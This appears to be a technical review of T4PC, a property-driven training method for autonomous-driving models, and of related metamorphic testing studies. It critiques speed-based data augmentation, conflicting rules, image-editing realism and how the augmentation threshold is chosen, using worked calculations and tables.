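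The formula does not specify how to measure the difference between two graphs. One common method counts the changes needed to turn one graph into the other. The graph of a car standing at a stop sign might differ from that of a car approaching the sign only in the speed value. To match the first graph, the graph of a motorway frame would also need a sign and its links to the car.

The definition has two weaknesses. The distance is undefined when no example in the dataset meets the precondition, which is when new examples are most needed. It also measures how far x is from existing examples rather than how much of x would have to change to meet the precondition. A standing car at a quiet rural stop sign needs only a new speed value, but it may rank as distant if every moving example comes from a crowded city street.

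For TCP, Toledo and colleagues used a simpler selection. They took the frames that met every stop-sign precondition except possibly the one on speed, less than 0.7 per cent of the dataset, and changed the speed values. This created new cases where the rule applied and also varied the speed in existing ones. In the paper's example, the speed of a moving car near a stop sign becomes 0.5 m/s, and the rule applies both before and after the change.

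### Rules that contradict each other

Two properties can apply at the same moment and require incompatible outputs. T4PC finds pairs of properties whose preconditions both hold in at least one example, and uses a solver to check whether any output meets both postconditions. If none does, the developer has to rewrite the properties. The check takes less than 0.01 seconds for all eight properties. Checking pairs is enough here because if every two of the allowed output ranges overlap, all of them share at least one value.

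Some of the eight rules conflict. Suppose the ego vehicle has stopped at a stop sign and another car is 8 metres ahead in the same lane. The vehicle-ahead rule requires braking, because the other car is within 10 metres. The rule for a stopped car requires full acceleration, because nothing is within 7 metres. The team never trained a model on both rules. It used the two stop-sign rules for TCP and the first four rules for the driving system Interfuser.

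The solver would report this conflict only if the dataset contained such a scene. Toledo and colleagues argue that such gaps do not harm training, because a conflict that never occurs in the data cannot affect the penalties. This is correct, but the trained model may still encounter the situation on the road.

### Changing a number or inserting a car

The T4PC paper illustrates two ways to make a precondition true, using the rule that a car travelling faster than 5 km/h must stop if the car in front is stopping. If the image shows brake lights ahead but the speed is 2 km/h, the developer can replace the speed with a higher one. If the speed is 10 km/h but the road is empty, the developer can insert a car into the image.

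Changing the speed doesn't alter the image, and its effect on the scene graph is known exactly. It is only uncertain whether the recorded control output is still right at the new speed. Inserting a car creates the same problem, and it is usually worse. A driver on an empty road may have been accelerating, so the old label would be wrong after the insertion, and a postcondition that allows a range of outputs doesn't specify which one to use as the new label.

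The edited image also has to be believable. For this step the paper points to the method that Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, developed for testing networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Fuzzing means testing a program with large numbers of randomly altered inputs. Like RMT, their tool pastes in cut-outs from other photographs. A car keeps the pixel position it had in its original photograph. It accepts the result only if three conditions hold:

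- The vanishing points of the two photographs lie in the same quarter of the image, which makes the perspectives roughly compatible.
- The lower left corner of the car's outline box is on the road.
- The median brightness of the car is within about 2 per cent of that of the area it covers.

These checks let many errors through. The paper shows a car far too small for its surroundings, another pasted over a person walking a dog, and a third with bright reflections under a cloudy sky. The tool never adds shadows. When it changes a car's colour, the brake lights can change too, which would invalidate an example for a rule about a stopping car.

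Woodlief and colleagues generated 150,000 images by adding cars, adding people and recolouring cars, and ran five networks on them. In 884 images, at least one network's share of correctly labelled pixels fell by at least one percentage point compared with the original image. The three researchers inspected every case with a drop of at least five points and a tenth of the cases with smaller drops. They counted an image as a false positive if any of them found it unrealistic.

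| Network | False positives, drop of 1–5 points | Drop of 5–10 points | Drop over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA SemSeg | 11% | 67% | 50% |
| EfficientPS | 43% | 47% | 53% |
| DecoupleSegNet | 38% | 75% | no cases |
| SDCNet | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| HRNetV2+OCR | 28% | 67% | no cases |

Some of these percentages are based on very few images, since only 20 drops exceeded ten points. They also cover only the images that worsened a network's performance, which were less than 1 per cent of those generated. The share of unrealistic images among the other 149,000 is unknown.

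A tester has to review only the suspicious images, which takes a few seconds each, but training would use all of them. The researchers considered checking even 24,000 by hand too laborious. They tried to train a network to separate realistic edits from unrealistic ones, but it learned to tell edited photographs from originals instead. A driving model could pick up the same cues. If every inserted car lacks a shadow and comes with a braking label, the model may learn to brake for cars without shadows.

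### Matching traffic rules to scenes

A motorway scene cannot test a metamorphic relation about school zones, so each relation needs suitable source cases. *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used language models to extract relations from traffic rules and match them to such cases. The study selected 38 rules from Germany and 72 from California. Three language models used a fixed list of terms to rewrite each rule in the form "given a type of road, when the scene changes in this way, then the car should respond like this". An automatic check then selected the best version.

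Each source case was a one-second video clip. GPT-4o described the weather, road type and surrounding objects, and the tool added the recorded speed and steering. The tool then searched for a metamorphic relation that fitted this description. Finally, it edited an image, for instance by adding a red light, and generated a short video from it.

Three experts in metamorphic testing judged whether the relations were consistent with the original rules. They agreed or strongly agreed in 93.3 per cent of ratings for Germany and 94.4 per cent for California. Their objections were mostly about missing preconditions. For example, one relation required a car to keep its current speed when a green light appears, which is wrong if the car is standing still. Liang and colleagues reply that the matching step excludes such cases. But that step depends on a language model following an instruction to choose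 a relation that fits the speed, whereas T4PC evaluates an explicit condition.

The matching did work well for road types. The table compares AutoMT with nine expert-written relations and two simpler uses of GPT-4o. Each cell gives the result for Germany, then California.

| Method | Road type still matches | Intended change is visible | Test is valid overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMT | 98.9% / 97.7% | 46.4% / 50.2% | 40.7% / 47.9% |
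| Relations written by experts | 99.2% / 99.8% | 50.6% / 38.9% | 50.4% / 38.8% |
| GPT-4o without traffic rules | 82.6% / 78.4% | 44.9% / 43.6% | 36.1% / 32.1% |
| GPT-4o with traffic rules but no fixed terms | 80.4% / 60.5% | 39.1% / 32.6% | 31.5% / 19.6% |

Image editing was the main obstacle. AutoMT used much newer tools than cut-and-paste, but the intended change was visible in only about half of its tests. The overall figures are also not fully independent, because the validity checks relied partly on GPT-4o, which had done the matching.

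Liang and colleagues ran the tests on six driving models that predict speed and steering from images. AutoMT had the highest violation rate for every model in both regions, between 9 and 28 per cent, compared with 5 to 16 per cent for the experts' relations. A higher rate is better only if the violations are real errors. Fifteen licensed drivers judged the models' responses in 118 pairs of videos, and their judgements matched AutoMT's results 66.2 per cent of the time. Given how often the drivers and AutoMT each flagged an error, chance would produce about 50 per cent agreement. The drivers considered roughly a third of the responses flagged by AutoMT reasonable.

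They also saw errors that AutoMT missed. In one test a model slowed down for an added red light, which satisfied the relation, but the drivers expected it to stop. A similar objection applies to T4PC's red-light postcondition, because an acceleration of −0.25 does not ensure that a car stops before the junction.

### Perfect graphs and real cameras

A serious objection to T4PC's results is that the scene graphs contained no errors. Toledo and colleagues took them directly from the driving simulator CARLA, which records the position of every car and the colour of every light, so that they could study the training method separately from mistakes in perception. The experiments therefore do not show how well T4PC works when a program builds the graphs from camera images.

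*Monitoring Safety Properties for Autonomous Driving Systems with Vision-Language Models* (Toledo, Elbaum and colleagues) measures how accurately vision-language models can extract such relations from real photographs in the public driving datasets nuScenes, Waymo and KITTI. The models had to determine whether vehicles, people and bicycles were to the left, to the right or in front, and whether they were within 25 metres, 25 to 40 metres away or 40 to 60 metres away. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of reported relations that are correct with the share of actual relations that the model reports, with 1 being a perfect score.

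| Model | List all relations | Answer yes-or-no questions | List relations for each marked object | Answer yes-or-no questions for each marked object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| LLaVA 1.5 after fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The best score, 0.93, depended on correct bounding boxes from the datasets' annotations. Without them, the best score was 0.74. The fine-tuned model's training and test images came from the same three datasets, so it may do worse on images from an unfamiliar camera. RoadScene2Vec, an older program that produces scene graphs for driving, scored 0.51 on nuScenes and 0 on KITTI, whose images are wider. GPT-4 Turbo and LLaVA 1.5 are now several generations old, and current models may need less help.

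The team then used the fine-tuned model to check three braking rules on 199 Waymo sequences. It found 27 of the 34 violations and raised four false alarms. It also correctly reported no violation in 560 checks, but in 537 of these the car was below the speed at which the rule applies. Those 537 results did not depend on recognising objects, so they are not evidence of the vision model's accuracy.

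Even a perfect score on this task would not be enough for T4PC, because each of its eight rules needs at least one of lanes, traffic lights or stop signs, and the relations cover none of these. The distances are also coarser than those in T4PC's rules, which depend on limits of 7 and 10 metres. One missed violation involved a car about 40 metres away that the model placed in the next distance range.

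Errors do the most damage when the situation is rare. Suppose a program recognises 95 per cent of the frames with a moving car at a stop sign but also wrongly selects 1 per cent of all other frames. In TCP's dataset it would find 867 of the 913 real cases and add about 2,050 false ones, so 70 per cent of the frames it selected would be wrong. T4PC would then ignore correct labels in these frames and train the model to brake where there is no stop sign, and augmenting the frames would add more such errors.

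This problem is easier to solve for training than for a moving car. T4PC needs scene graphs only during data preparation and training, so people could review the selected frames. Reviewing 2,900 frames at five seconds each would take about four hours. Finding the 46 real cases that the program missed would be much harder, because they would be scattered among more than 200,000 other frames.

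## When a change of speed may leave the control output unchanged

Changing a speed value is easier than pasting a car into a photograph, but the altered example still needs a correct label. For their stop-sign examples, Toledo and colleagues defined the output function g as the identity, so each new example kept the recorded steering and acceleration. Their reason was that "changing the speed should not change the output". Written out as an argument, this becomes:

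- The scene stays the same when only the speed value changes.
- The correct action depends only on the scene.
- Therefore the recorded action is also correct at the new speed.

Changing only the speed input leaves the image, and so the scene, unchanged. But the correct action generally depends on speed as well as the scene, or there would be little reason to give a driving model its speed. In a particular situation, how wrong it is to assume that the action depends only on the scene depends on which output the model produces and how far the speed changes.

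### Steering through a bend

A car keeping to its lane must follow the same curve at 20 km/h as at 70 km/h. If a model outputs the curvature of the path, as DAVE-2 did, the lane-keeping label is the same at both speeds. Many models output the angle of the front wheels instead. For the two systems that Toledo and colleagues fine-tuned, steering values of −1 and 1 represent 70 degrees to either side.

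The wheel angle depends on speed because tyres slip sideways a little in a bend, and the faster the car goes, the more they slip. The simplest description of this is the bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel:

angle = L/R + K·v²/R

L is the distance between the axles and R is the radius of the bend, both in metres. The speed v is in metres per second. The first term gives an angle in radians. In the second term, v²/R is the sideways acceleration in m/s², and K is the extra steering angle the car needs per unit of that acceleration. K is positive for most ordinary cars, so they need more steering as they go faster.

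For a car with wheelbase L = 2.7 m in a bend of radius R = 100 m, the first term, L/R, is 0.027 radians, or 1.55°. We assume that the car needs 2 extra degrees of steering for every 9.81 m/s² (1 g) of sideways acceleration. At 5 m/s the sideways acceleration is 0.25 m/s², which adds 0.05° and gives a total of 1.6°. At 20 m/s it is 4 m/s², which adds 0.8° and gives 2.4°.

A difference of 0.8° would pass a test with a tolerance of only 1°, and DeepRoad's strictest bound was 10°. In normal driving the difference is seldom much larger, because the sideways acceleration rarely goes much above 4 m/s².

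The error matters more in training, because the label itself is wrong. A car that steers 1.6° at 20 m/s follows a circle with a radius of 148 metres, and after one second it is about 65 centimetres outside its intended path. The model would see this in the next image and could correct it. But the labels are wrong in a consistent direction, with too little steering whenever the speed was raised and too much whenever it was lowered. A model trained on many such examples would learn to ignore the effect of speed on the steering needed, which a good driver allows for.

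At 40 m/s the same bend would require a sideways acceleration of 16 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can provide, so no steering angle is correct and the car should have braked earlier. The curvature itself depends on speed when a car has to return to its lane within a fixed time. In the earlier calculation for DAVE-2's off-centre views, doubling the speed reduced the correct label to a quarter of its value.

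### Braking by the right amount

A car travelling at speed v needs a constant deceleration of v²/(2d) to stop within a distance d. The table lists this deceleration for d = 10 metres, ignoring reaction time.

| Speed | Deceleration needed | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 0.1 m/s² | barely noticeable |
| 20 km/h | 1.5 m/s² | gentle braking |
| 30 km/h | 3.5 m/s² | firm braking |
| 50 km/h | 9.6 m/s² | about the limit on a dry road |
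| 60 km/h | 13.9 m/s² | beyond ordinary tyres |

Braking is correct in every row, but the correct amount of braking differs by a factor of about 100 between 5 and 50 km/h.

In the T4PC paper's example, the rule to stop behind a stopping car applies above 5 km/h, and the recorded speed is 2 km/h. The function f draws a new speed at random from a chosen range, once for each copy the developer wants, and g leaves the recorded output unchanged.

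At 2 km/h a car needs a deceleration of only 0.015 m/s² to stop within 10 metres. The driver may not be touching the brake, or may be creeping forward to close the gap. A recorded label of slight acceleration is plainly wrong at any speed the rule covers, but T4PC masks labels that violate a property, so this one would do no harm.

A label with light braking is harder to catch. Suppose the rule accepts any acceleration of −0.25 or less, as T4PC's red-light rule does, and the recorded value is exactly −0.25. If full braking slows the car at 8 m/s² and the brakes respond in proportion, the label represents a deceleration of 2 m/s². If f raises the speed to 50 km/h, the car needs 48 metres to stop. It would reach the other car, 10 metres ahead, at about 45 km/h. The label satisfies the rule, so masking leaves it in the training data.

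A different g would fix this. The required deceleration grows with the square of the speed, so multiplying the deceleration by (new speed/old speed)² keeps the stopping point the same. A driver who brakes at 1 m/s² from 20 km/h would have to brake at 4 m/s² from 40 km/h. The developer has to know how the model's acceleration output converts to m/s², and the brakes must be able to produce the resulting deceleration. The identity remains a good approximation for small changes in speed, since a 2 per cent error in the speed reading changes the required braking by only about 4 per cent. Toledo and colleagues say that the speed change also helps to make the network more robust, but they do not specify what it becomes more robust to. Greater robustness to small errors in the speed reading is a reasonable expectation.

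Sometimes even the decision to brake depends on speed. Suppose a traffic light turns yellow when a car is 20 metres from the stop line. At 30 km/h, the car can stop by braking at a comfortable 1.7 m/s². At 60 km/h, it would need 6.9 m/s², close to an emergency stop, so the driver would usually do better to continue. The camera image can be identical at both speeds. T4PC's rule, however, treats yellow like red and requires braking in both cases. Whether "accelerate" is the right instruction also depends on speed, since a car setting off at a green light should accelerate but one already at the speed limit should not.

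### Either side of 0.1 m/s

The two stop-sign rules are an extreme case because the required output reverses at 0.1 m/s, from strong acceleration to full braking. Toledo and colleagues took the 0.1 m/s threshold from CARLA's low-level controller, which uses it to decide whether a car has stopped.

The table shows how changing the speed but not the label affects an example near a stop sign with a clear road ahead.

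| Recorded speed | Recorded action | New speed | Action the rules require | Is the old label right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | full braking | 0.5 m/s | full braking | yes |
| 0 m/s | strong acceleration | 0.05 m/s | strong acceleration | yes |
| 3 m/s | full braking | 0 m/s | strong acceleration | no |
| 0 m/s | strong acceleration | 0.5 m/s | full braking | no |
| 0 m/s | full braking | 0.5 m/s | full braking | yes |

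The control label can safely stay unchanged when the new speed is on the same side of the threshold as the original speed and the recorded driver obeyed the rule. In the last row, the speed crosses the threshold and the unchanged label becomes correct, but only because the driver was still braking when the rule for stopped cars already required acceleration.

In T4PC's example, a moving car is given a new speed of 0.5 m/s and still counts as moving. The published counts suggest that much of the augmentation instead changed moving cars to stopped ones or stopped cars to moving ones. The candidates were frames near a stop sign at any speed. Of the original frames, 913 fell under the rule for moving cars and 481 under the rule for stopped cars. T4PC generated 19 new examples for moving cars and 10 for stopped cars from each candidate, for totals of 26,505 and 13,860.

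Dividing these totals gives 1,395 candidates for the first rule and 1,386 for the second. Both numbers are far too large to come from only moving or only stopped frames, but they fit a pool of both. The second can be slightly smaller because the rule for stopped cars also requires a clear road. If the pool was mixed, about 480 of the candidates for the moving rule came from stopped cars, and about 900 of the candidates for the stopped rule came from moving cars. About 18,000 of the 40,000 new examples (45 per cent) would then have crossed the line between moving and stopped. The paper doesn't give this breakdown, so it is inferred from the totals, though they divide exactly in both cases.

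For these examples, the two rules require opposite outputs depending on speed, which contradicts the statement that speed should not change the output. Masking the labels that break a rule protects the training.

Suppose the data contain two nearly identical pictures of the same stop sign, one with the car arriving (label −1) and one with it setting off (label 0.75). Without masking, if f sets both speeds to 0.5 m/s, the model receives almost the same input twice with conflicting labels. The prediction that minimizes squared error is then the average, −0.125, which is very light braking and satisfies neither rule.

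Vehicle is a specification language for neural networks and is unrelated to cars, but its *Property-Driven Training* text describes the same problem for classifiers. If a developer makes copies around a data point that keep its label, and the true class boundary runs through them, some copies get the wrong label. Copies of neighbouring points can also get contradictory labels. The text adds that a network should be less certain about inputs closer to the boundary, which a fixed label cannot represent.

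That last point applies only partly to stop signs, because the boundary at 0.1 m/s comes from the rules. A car that accelerates from rest at 2 m/s² passes that speed after 0.05 seconds.

Even on the safe side of the boundary, a label that follows the rule can still describe poor driving. A car moving at 0.5 m/s, 9 metres from the sign, should normally roll on towards the stop line. The rule requires full braking, which would stop the car within about 2 centimetres, nearly 9 metres too early.

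### Keeping the steering unchanged around an obstacle

Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a similar relation in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, which extends their earlier search method to compare two versions of a driving system. The relation, one of 11 in the paper and taken from older work, is that when a car detects an obstacle and tries to avoid a collision, raising or lowering the car's own speed by some factor should leave its steering unchanged. This covers only steering in that situation, so it does not support keeping a braking label at a stop sign.

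The team tested Interfuser in the simulator CARLA, using the version its developers had released and one that the team had retrained on newly collected data. They ran every test on both versions and measured how far each violated the relation. For a quantity that should stay unchanged, this measure can be the average distance between the two curves beyond a tolerance. They used differential testing, which compares two programs on the same inputs, to search for tests in which the two versions violated the relation to very different degrees. Each search was limited to 500 simulations. The team ran promising tests three times and took the median, because the simulator doesn't behave identically every time.

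The main results of Yousefizadeh and colleagues concern the relations that require a lower speed. For these, the search found tests with an average difference of 1.55 between the versions, compared with 1.01 for an ordinary genetic algorithm and 1.11 for random search. They say the results for the six steering relations are consistent with these. This is good evidence for the search method, but it doesn't show whether the relation is true. If the correct steering does change with speed, a version that changes it correctly gets a worse score than one that doesn't, and the search counts that difference as a success.

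A rough calculation shows where the relation is plausible. Suppose an obstacle lies 30 metres ahead and the car has to move 2 metres sideways to pass it. If the car curves one way for 15 metres and the other way for the next 15, each arc has a radius of about 112 metres. The wheel angles below are for the same car as before.

| Speed | Braking needed to stop in time | Sideways acceleration when swerving | Wheel angle when swerving |
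|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.4 m/s² | 0.2 m/s² | 1.4° |
| 10 m/s | 1.7 m/s² | 0.9 m/s² | 1.6° |
| 20 m/s | 6.7 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² | 2.1° |
| 30 m/s | 15 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 3.0° |

The wheel angle changes by only 0.7° between 5 and 20 m/s, so a car that swerves at both speeds satisfies the relation to within one degree. At 30 m/s the tyres are near their limit and the bicycle model is no longer reliable.

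The larger difficulty is that the right decision can depend on speed. At 5 m/s a car can stop comfortably without steering, whereas at 20 m/s swerving may be much gentler than stopping. The relation assumes that the car has already decided to steer around the obstacle and will take the same path at both speeds.

The comparison also has to account for differences in timing. On the same path, a car at 10 m/s spends 1.5 seconds on each arc and a car at 20 m/s spends 0.75 seconds. Comparing the two steering curves second by second would therefore show a violation even if both cars drove perfectly. The method allows testers to align the curves first, which removes much of this effect. In a closed loop, the driving system also controls its own speed, so a change in the starting speed may largely disappear before the car reaches the obstacle.

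The relation is therefore a reasonable way to find suspicious behaviour if someone reviews the violations. Using it to generate steering labels would require limiting the speeds and checking that the car should still swerve.

### Speed values that contradict the other inputs

T4PC changes only the speed value in a recording. If the model also receives successive images, the car's past positions or several lidar scans, these still reflect the original speed. In a simulator, changing the car's speed also changes everything else the car senses.

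At ten images per second, for example, a car moves 5 centimetres between images at 0.5 m/s and 1.4 metres at 50 km/h. If a developer changes only the speed value from one to the other, the images no longer match it. No car could have recorded that input, so it is unclear what a correct controller should do with it. The model may learn to rely on the images and ignore the speed value, and would then learn nothing from the augmentation about how to behave at the new speed.

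This objection is much weaker for a model that receives only one image, such as TCP, introduced in *Trajectory-guided Control Prediction for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022). A photograph of a stop sign 8 metres away could be taken from a car moving at 0.5 m/s or at 5 m/s, so pairing it with either speed gives an input that could occur on a real road. Motion blur or the dip of the car's nose under hard braking can reveal the original speed, but both are weak clues at the low speeds near a stop sign.

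The labels can also contradict each other. TCP has two branches. One directly outputs steering, throttle and brake for the present moment and several future steps. The other outputs waypoints, the positions the car should reach at fixed times, which a separate controller turns into control commands. Wu and colleagues explain that the distance between consecutive waypoints represents the desired speed. The label for the waypoint branch therefore contains its own speed.

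Suppose the waypoints are half a second apart and the recorded car brakes gently, at 2 m/s², from 6 m/s. Its first two waypoints are then 2.75 and 5 metres ahead, and the 2.25 metres between them give a desired speed of 4.5 m/s. If f changes the speed input to 0.5 m/s and g keeps all the labels, the control branch learns to brake in this situation, but the waypoint branch learns a path with a desired speed of 4.5 m/s for a car travelling at 0.5 m/s, so the controller would accelerate.

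The two branches share an image encoder. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), which builds on TCP, describes the final action as a weighted combination of the two branches' actions. If the branches learn opposite responses, the effects on the final action could therefore partly cancel out.

It is unclear how much this affected T4PC. Toledo and colleagues trained TCP with all its usual labels and describe g as the identity, and they don't mention adjusting the waypoints. But the contradiction is small for a car that brakes fully. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 6 m/s stops in 0.75 seconds, so its later waypoints coincide and represent a desired speed of zero. The stop-sign rule accepts only full braking from a moving car, and masking removes examples with gentler braking.

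A developer could avoid both kinds of contradiction by changing everything that depends on speed. Past positions and waypoints are easy to recalculate for a new speed, but successive images are harder to adjust. Leaving out every second image makes the car appear to travel twice as fast, but it also doubles the apparent speed of all other traffic.

### Conditions for keeping the label

The inertia problem gives developers a reason to vary the speed in training data, but it doesn't make the recorded label right at the new speed. The label can stay as it is if the following conditions hold:

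- **The same rules apply.** The old and new speeds lie on the same side of every speed at which the required action changes, such as 0.1 m/s at a stop sign or the speed limit on an open road. If a rule newly applies, the recorded action must already satisfy it.
- **The same manoeuvre is still right.** A car that could stop for a yellow light at the old speed can still do so at the new one, and a car that steered around an obstacle still has reason to.
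- **The recorded amount is still acceptable.** This is true of full braking when the car still needs it, and of steering in a gentle bend. It is true of partial braking only if the speed changes little or the car has plenty of room.
- **The inputs agree.** The model receives nothing else that reveals the old speed, or f changes those inputs as well.
- **The labels agree.** Waypoints and future control commands fit the new speed, or g recalculates them.

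A program could check much of this. T4PC already has data on each car's speed and which rules apply, and its scene graphs contain approximate distances to other objects. The program could calculate the braking that a new speed would require, compare it with the recorded label, and reject the copy if the two differ too much.

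## How the share of augmented data is chosen

Once a developer knows which speed changes are safe, they must decide how many altered copies to make. In T4PC, this depends on a sufficiency threshold δ, the smallest share of the training set that must satisfy a property's precondition. If the actual share is below δ, a formula gives the number of examples to add.

### From a threshold to a number

Suppose a dataset has N examples, of which n meet the precondition. Adding t new examples that all meet it changes the share to (n + t)/(N + t), so t must satisfy

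(n + t)/(N + t) ≥ δ.

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in t gives t(1 − δ) ≥ δN − n. The smallest whole number that satisfies this is

t = ⌈(δN − n)/(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

The divisor is needed because every new example also enlarges the dataset. Suppose 20 of 1,000 examples are relevant and the threshold is 10 per cent, or 100 examples. Adding 80 relevant examples would give 100 out of 1,080, which is only 9.3 per cent. Each new example raises the target by 0.1 examples, so it reduces the shortfall by only 0.9. The developer therefore needs 80/0.9, or 89 after rounding up.

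TCP's training data had 206,268 frames from three simulated towns. Only 913 of them (0.44 per cent) fell under the rule for a moving car at a stop sign, and 481 (0.23 per cent) fell under the rule for a stopped car. Toledo and colleagues set δ at 10 per cent for the first rule and 5 per cent for the second. They wanted shares closer to those in their earlier experiments, and more examples of stopping than of setting off because TCP had trouble stopping. They describe the exact values as arbitrary.

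Applied separately, the two rules require 21,905 and 10,350 new examples. The table shows how the first number depends on δ. Its last column assumes that all copies come from the roughly 1,395 candidate frames near a stop sign.

| δ for the moving-car rule | New examples needed | Copies of each candidate frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,162 | 1 |
| 5% | 9,896 | 8 |
| 10% | 21,905 | 16 |
| 25% | 67,539 | 49 |
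| 50% | 204,442 | 147 |

### Two rules in one dataset

The formula handles one property at a time, but both sets of new examples go into the same dataset. Adding 21,905 and 10,350 examples brings the total to 238,523. Because each set lowers the other's share of the total, the moving-car rule then applies to 9.57 per cent of the examples and the stopped-car rule to 4.54 per cent, both below their thresholds.

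The number of frames to which neither rule applies determines how many new examples are needed to meet both thresholds. A car cannot be moving and stopped at once, so no frame falls under both rules, and 206,268 − 913 − 481 = 204,874 frames fall under neither. These make up the remaining 85 per cent of the final dataset, which therefore needs 204,874/0.85, or 241,029 examples. Moving cars need 10 per cent of that total, or 24,103, and stopped cars need 5 per cent, or 12,052, with all three figures rounded up. Subtracting the existing frames leaves 23,190 new examples for moving cars and 11,571 for stopped ones.

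By the same calculation, thresholds for rules that never apply together must add up to no more than 100 per cent. Ten such rules can each have a threshold of 10 per cent only if every frame in the dataset falls under one of them. Rules that overlap are easier to satisfy, since one example can count towards several.

Toledo and colleagues exceeded this minimum. They made 19 and 10 copies of each candidate, but 17 and 9 would have been enough. The 26,505 and 13,860 new examples brought the total to 246,633. The shares they report, 10.75 and 5.62 per cent, count only the new examples and rise to 11.12 and 5.81 per cent with the original frames included.

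### Forty thousand examples from 1,400 images

The new examples make up 16 per cent of the final dataset, but they contain no new images. They all come from about 1,400 frames, each of which now appears about 30 times with different speeds. The speed input varies much more than before, but the images still show the same stop signs from the same positions.

A share of 11 per cent can therefore describe very different datasets. Each row of this table adds 26,505 examples for the moving-car rule.

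| Source frames | Copies of each | New speeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,395 | 19 | 0.5 to 9.5 m/s |
| 1,395 | 19 | 0.1 to 1 m/s |
| 26,505 | 1 | one random speed per frame |
| 1 | 26,505 | 0.5 to 9.5 m/s |

The speed ranges are made up, since the only new speed that Toledo and colleagues mention is 0.5 m/s. The second dataset gives a model no additional training at normal approach speeds. The third would teach it far more about what stop signs look like, but would require recording 19 times as many frames near them. The fourth is useless, even though it passes the test for δ as well as the others do.

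The 1,400 frames have limited variety because consecutive frames of one approach look alike. If each approach supplied ten frames, there would be only about 140 approaches, all in three towns.

*Augmented Reality Meets Computer Vision* (2017) inserted computer-drawn cars into real street photographs to train networks that find cars, and separately varied the number of altered copies per image and the number of cars added to each copy. Training with one altered copy of each image was no better than training with real images alone. The paper attributes the benefit of augmentation mainly to the diversity that several copies provide. Adding more cars per copy helped at first, but large numbers of them began to cover the smaller real cars. The paper conjectures that a balanced mixture of real and synthetic data works best.

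This gives some support for making several copies, but each of those copies showed different cars. T4PC's copies differ only in one number, the speed. They can teach a model how to respond to speed, but there is little reason to expect the twentieth copy to help it recognise a stop sign behind a tree.

### What a fixed threshold gets right and wrong

A fixed threshold is easy to apply and audit, because the developer can state it before training and anyone with the dataset can check it by counting. Counting shows, for example, that Toledo and colleagues did not hold all rules to the same standard. The green-light rule applied to 9.01 per cent of the frames they collected for Interfuser, which they judged sufficient, but it would have needed augmentation under the 10 per cent threshold for moving cars at stop signs.

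A threshold also guarantees that training regularly includes cases where the rule applies. For TCP, augmentation raised the average number of moving cars at stop signs per batch from about one to about 28.

The main objection is that δ has no connection with risk. Adding an exact copy of a frame doubles its weight in the training loss, so an error on a frame that appears 30 times counts about 30 times as much as an error on a frame that appears once. Altered copies are not exact duplicates, but the comparison holds for what the model learns from the image.

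A developer could work in the other direction and begin with the cost. If an error in a relevant frame is c times as costly as one elsewhere, the corresponding share is

δ = cn/(N − n + cn).

For the 913 frames with moving cars, c = 10 gives a share of 4.3 per cent and c = 30 gives 11.8 per cent. A fixed δ instead gives the greatest weight to the rarest rule, regardless of how serious the errors it prevents are. If a rule applied to only 50 of TCP's frames, a 10 per cent threshold would make each of them count about 458 times.

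Changing the frequencies also affects how the model treats doubtful cases. Suppose a half-hidden red shape is 50 times as common in frames near a stop sign as in other frames. In the original dataset, where 0.68 per cent of frames fall under one of the stop-sign rules, about 25 per cent of the frames with such a shape would be near a stop sign. In the augmented dataset, where 16.9 per cent of frames fall under one of those rules, 91 per cent would be. A model trained on the augmented data would therefore learn to treat the shape as a stop sign, although on the simulated roads it usually isn't one. This caution may be right, but it should come from judging how bad needless braking is, not from an arbitrary choice of δ.

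In T4PC, the threshold δ also affects the weight of the property loss. This weight starts at zero and, after each pass through the data, increases by a fixed step times the sum of the penalties for that rule. As the formula is written, 30 times as many relevant examples with the same average penalty make the weight grow 30 times as fast. Two developers who use the same step but different thresholds therefore give the rule different importance, through both the number of relevant examples and the weight of the loss.

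Difficulty also matters, and the number of examples does not measure it. In their controlled experiment without property-based augmentation, Toledo and colleagues trained networks to follow one rule at a time and tested them in a town excluded from training. The table compares the average number of training frames to which each rule applied with the reduction in violations relative to ordinary training.

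| Rule | Frames that met the precondition | Fall in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Right edge | 210,000 | 100% |
| Red light | 121,000 | 80% |
| Vehicle ahead | 75,000 | 63% |
| Clear road | 57,000 | 34% |
| Green light | 23,000 | 68% |

More frames generally went with better results, but the green-light rule did twice as well as the clear-road rule with fewer than half the frames. The researchers explain that a green light is easy to recognise, whereas it is hard to tell from one camera whether a car is within 25 metres in the same lane. More than 83 per cent of the clear-road violations occurred in one town, where parked cars may have caused the network to make errors. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the share, since the rules differ in many other ways, but it does make a uniform threshold hard to justify. A 10 per cent share may be more than enough for an easy rule but do little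 for one whose precondition the model cannot detect.

### Balancing the batches

A developer can raise the share of rare cases in training without adding data by drawing them more often. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) divided its training data into eight bins by steering angle and drew equally from each, so that a batch of 120 contained 15 examples per bin. This gave more weight to large steering angles, which are rare in ordinary driving. Codevilla and colleagues had balanced batches in the same way by navigation command in their 2017 work on conditional imitation learning.

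The 2018 study compared a model trained with balanced steering angles to one trained without balancing. In the town used for training, the balanced model completed 92 per cent of its trips and the other model 88 per cent. In a new town with unfamiliar weather, they completed 56 and 36 per cent. Each test had only 25 trips, so the difference in the new town was 14 completed trips against 9, which could be due to chance. The mean squared steering error there was almost the same, at 0.0066 with balancing and 0.0065 without, so a developer who looked only at that error would have had no reason to balance the data.

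Eight equal bins are in effect eight thresholds of 12.5 per cent, which are as arbitrary as T4PC's. The number of bins and their boundaries determine how much weight a sharp bend receives. Steering bins would also not help with stop signs, because a car can brake for a sign while steering straight ahead. Bins for stop signs would have to depend on whether a precondition holds.

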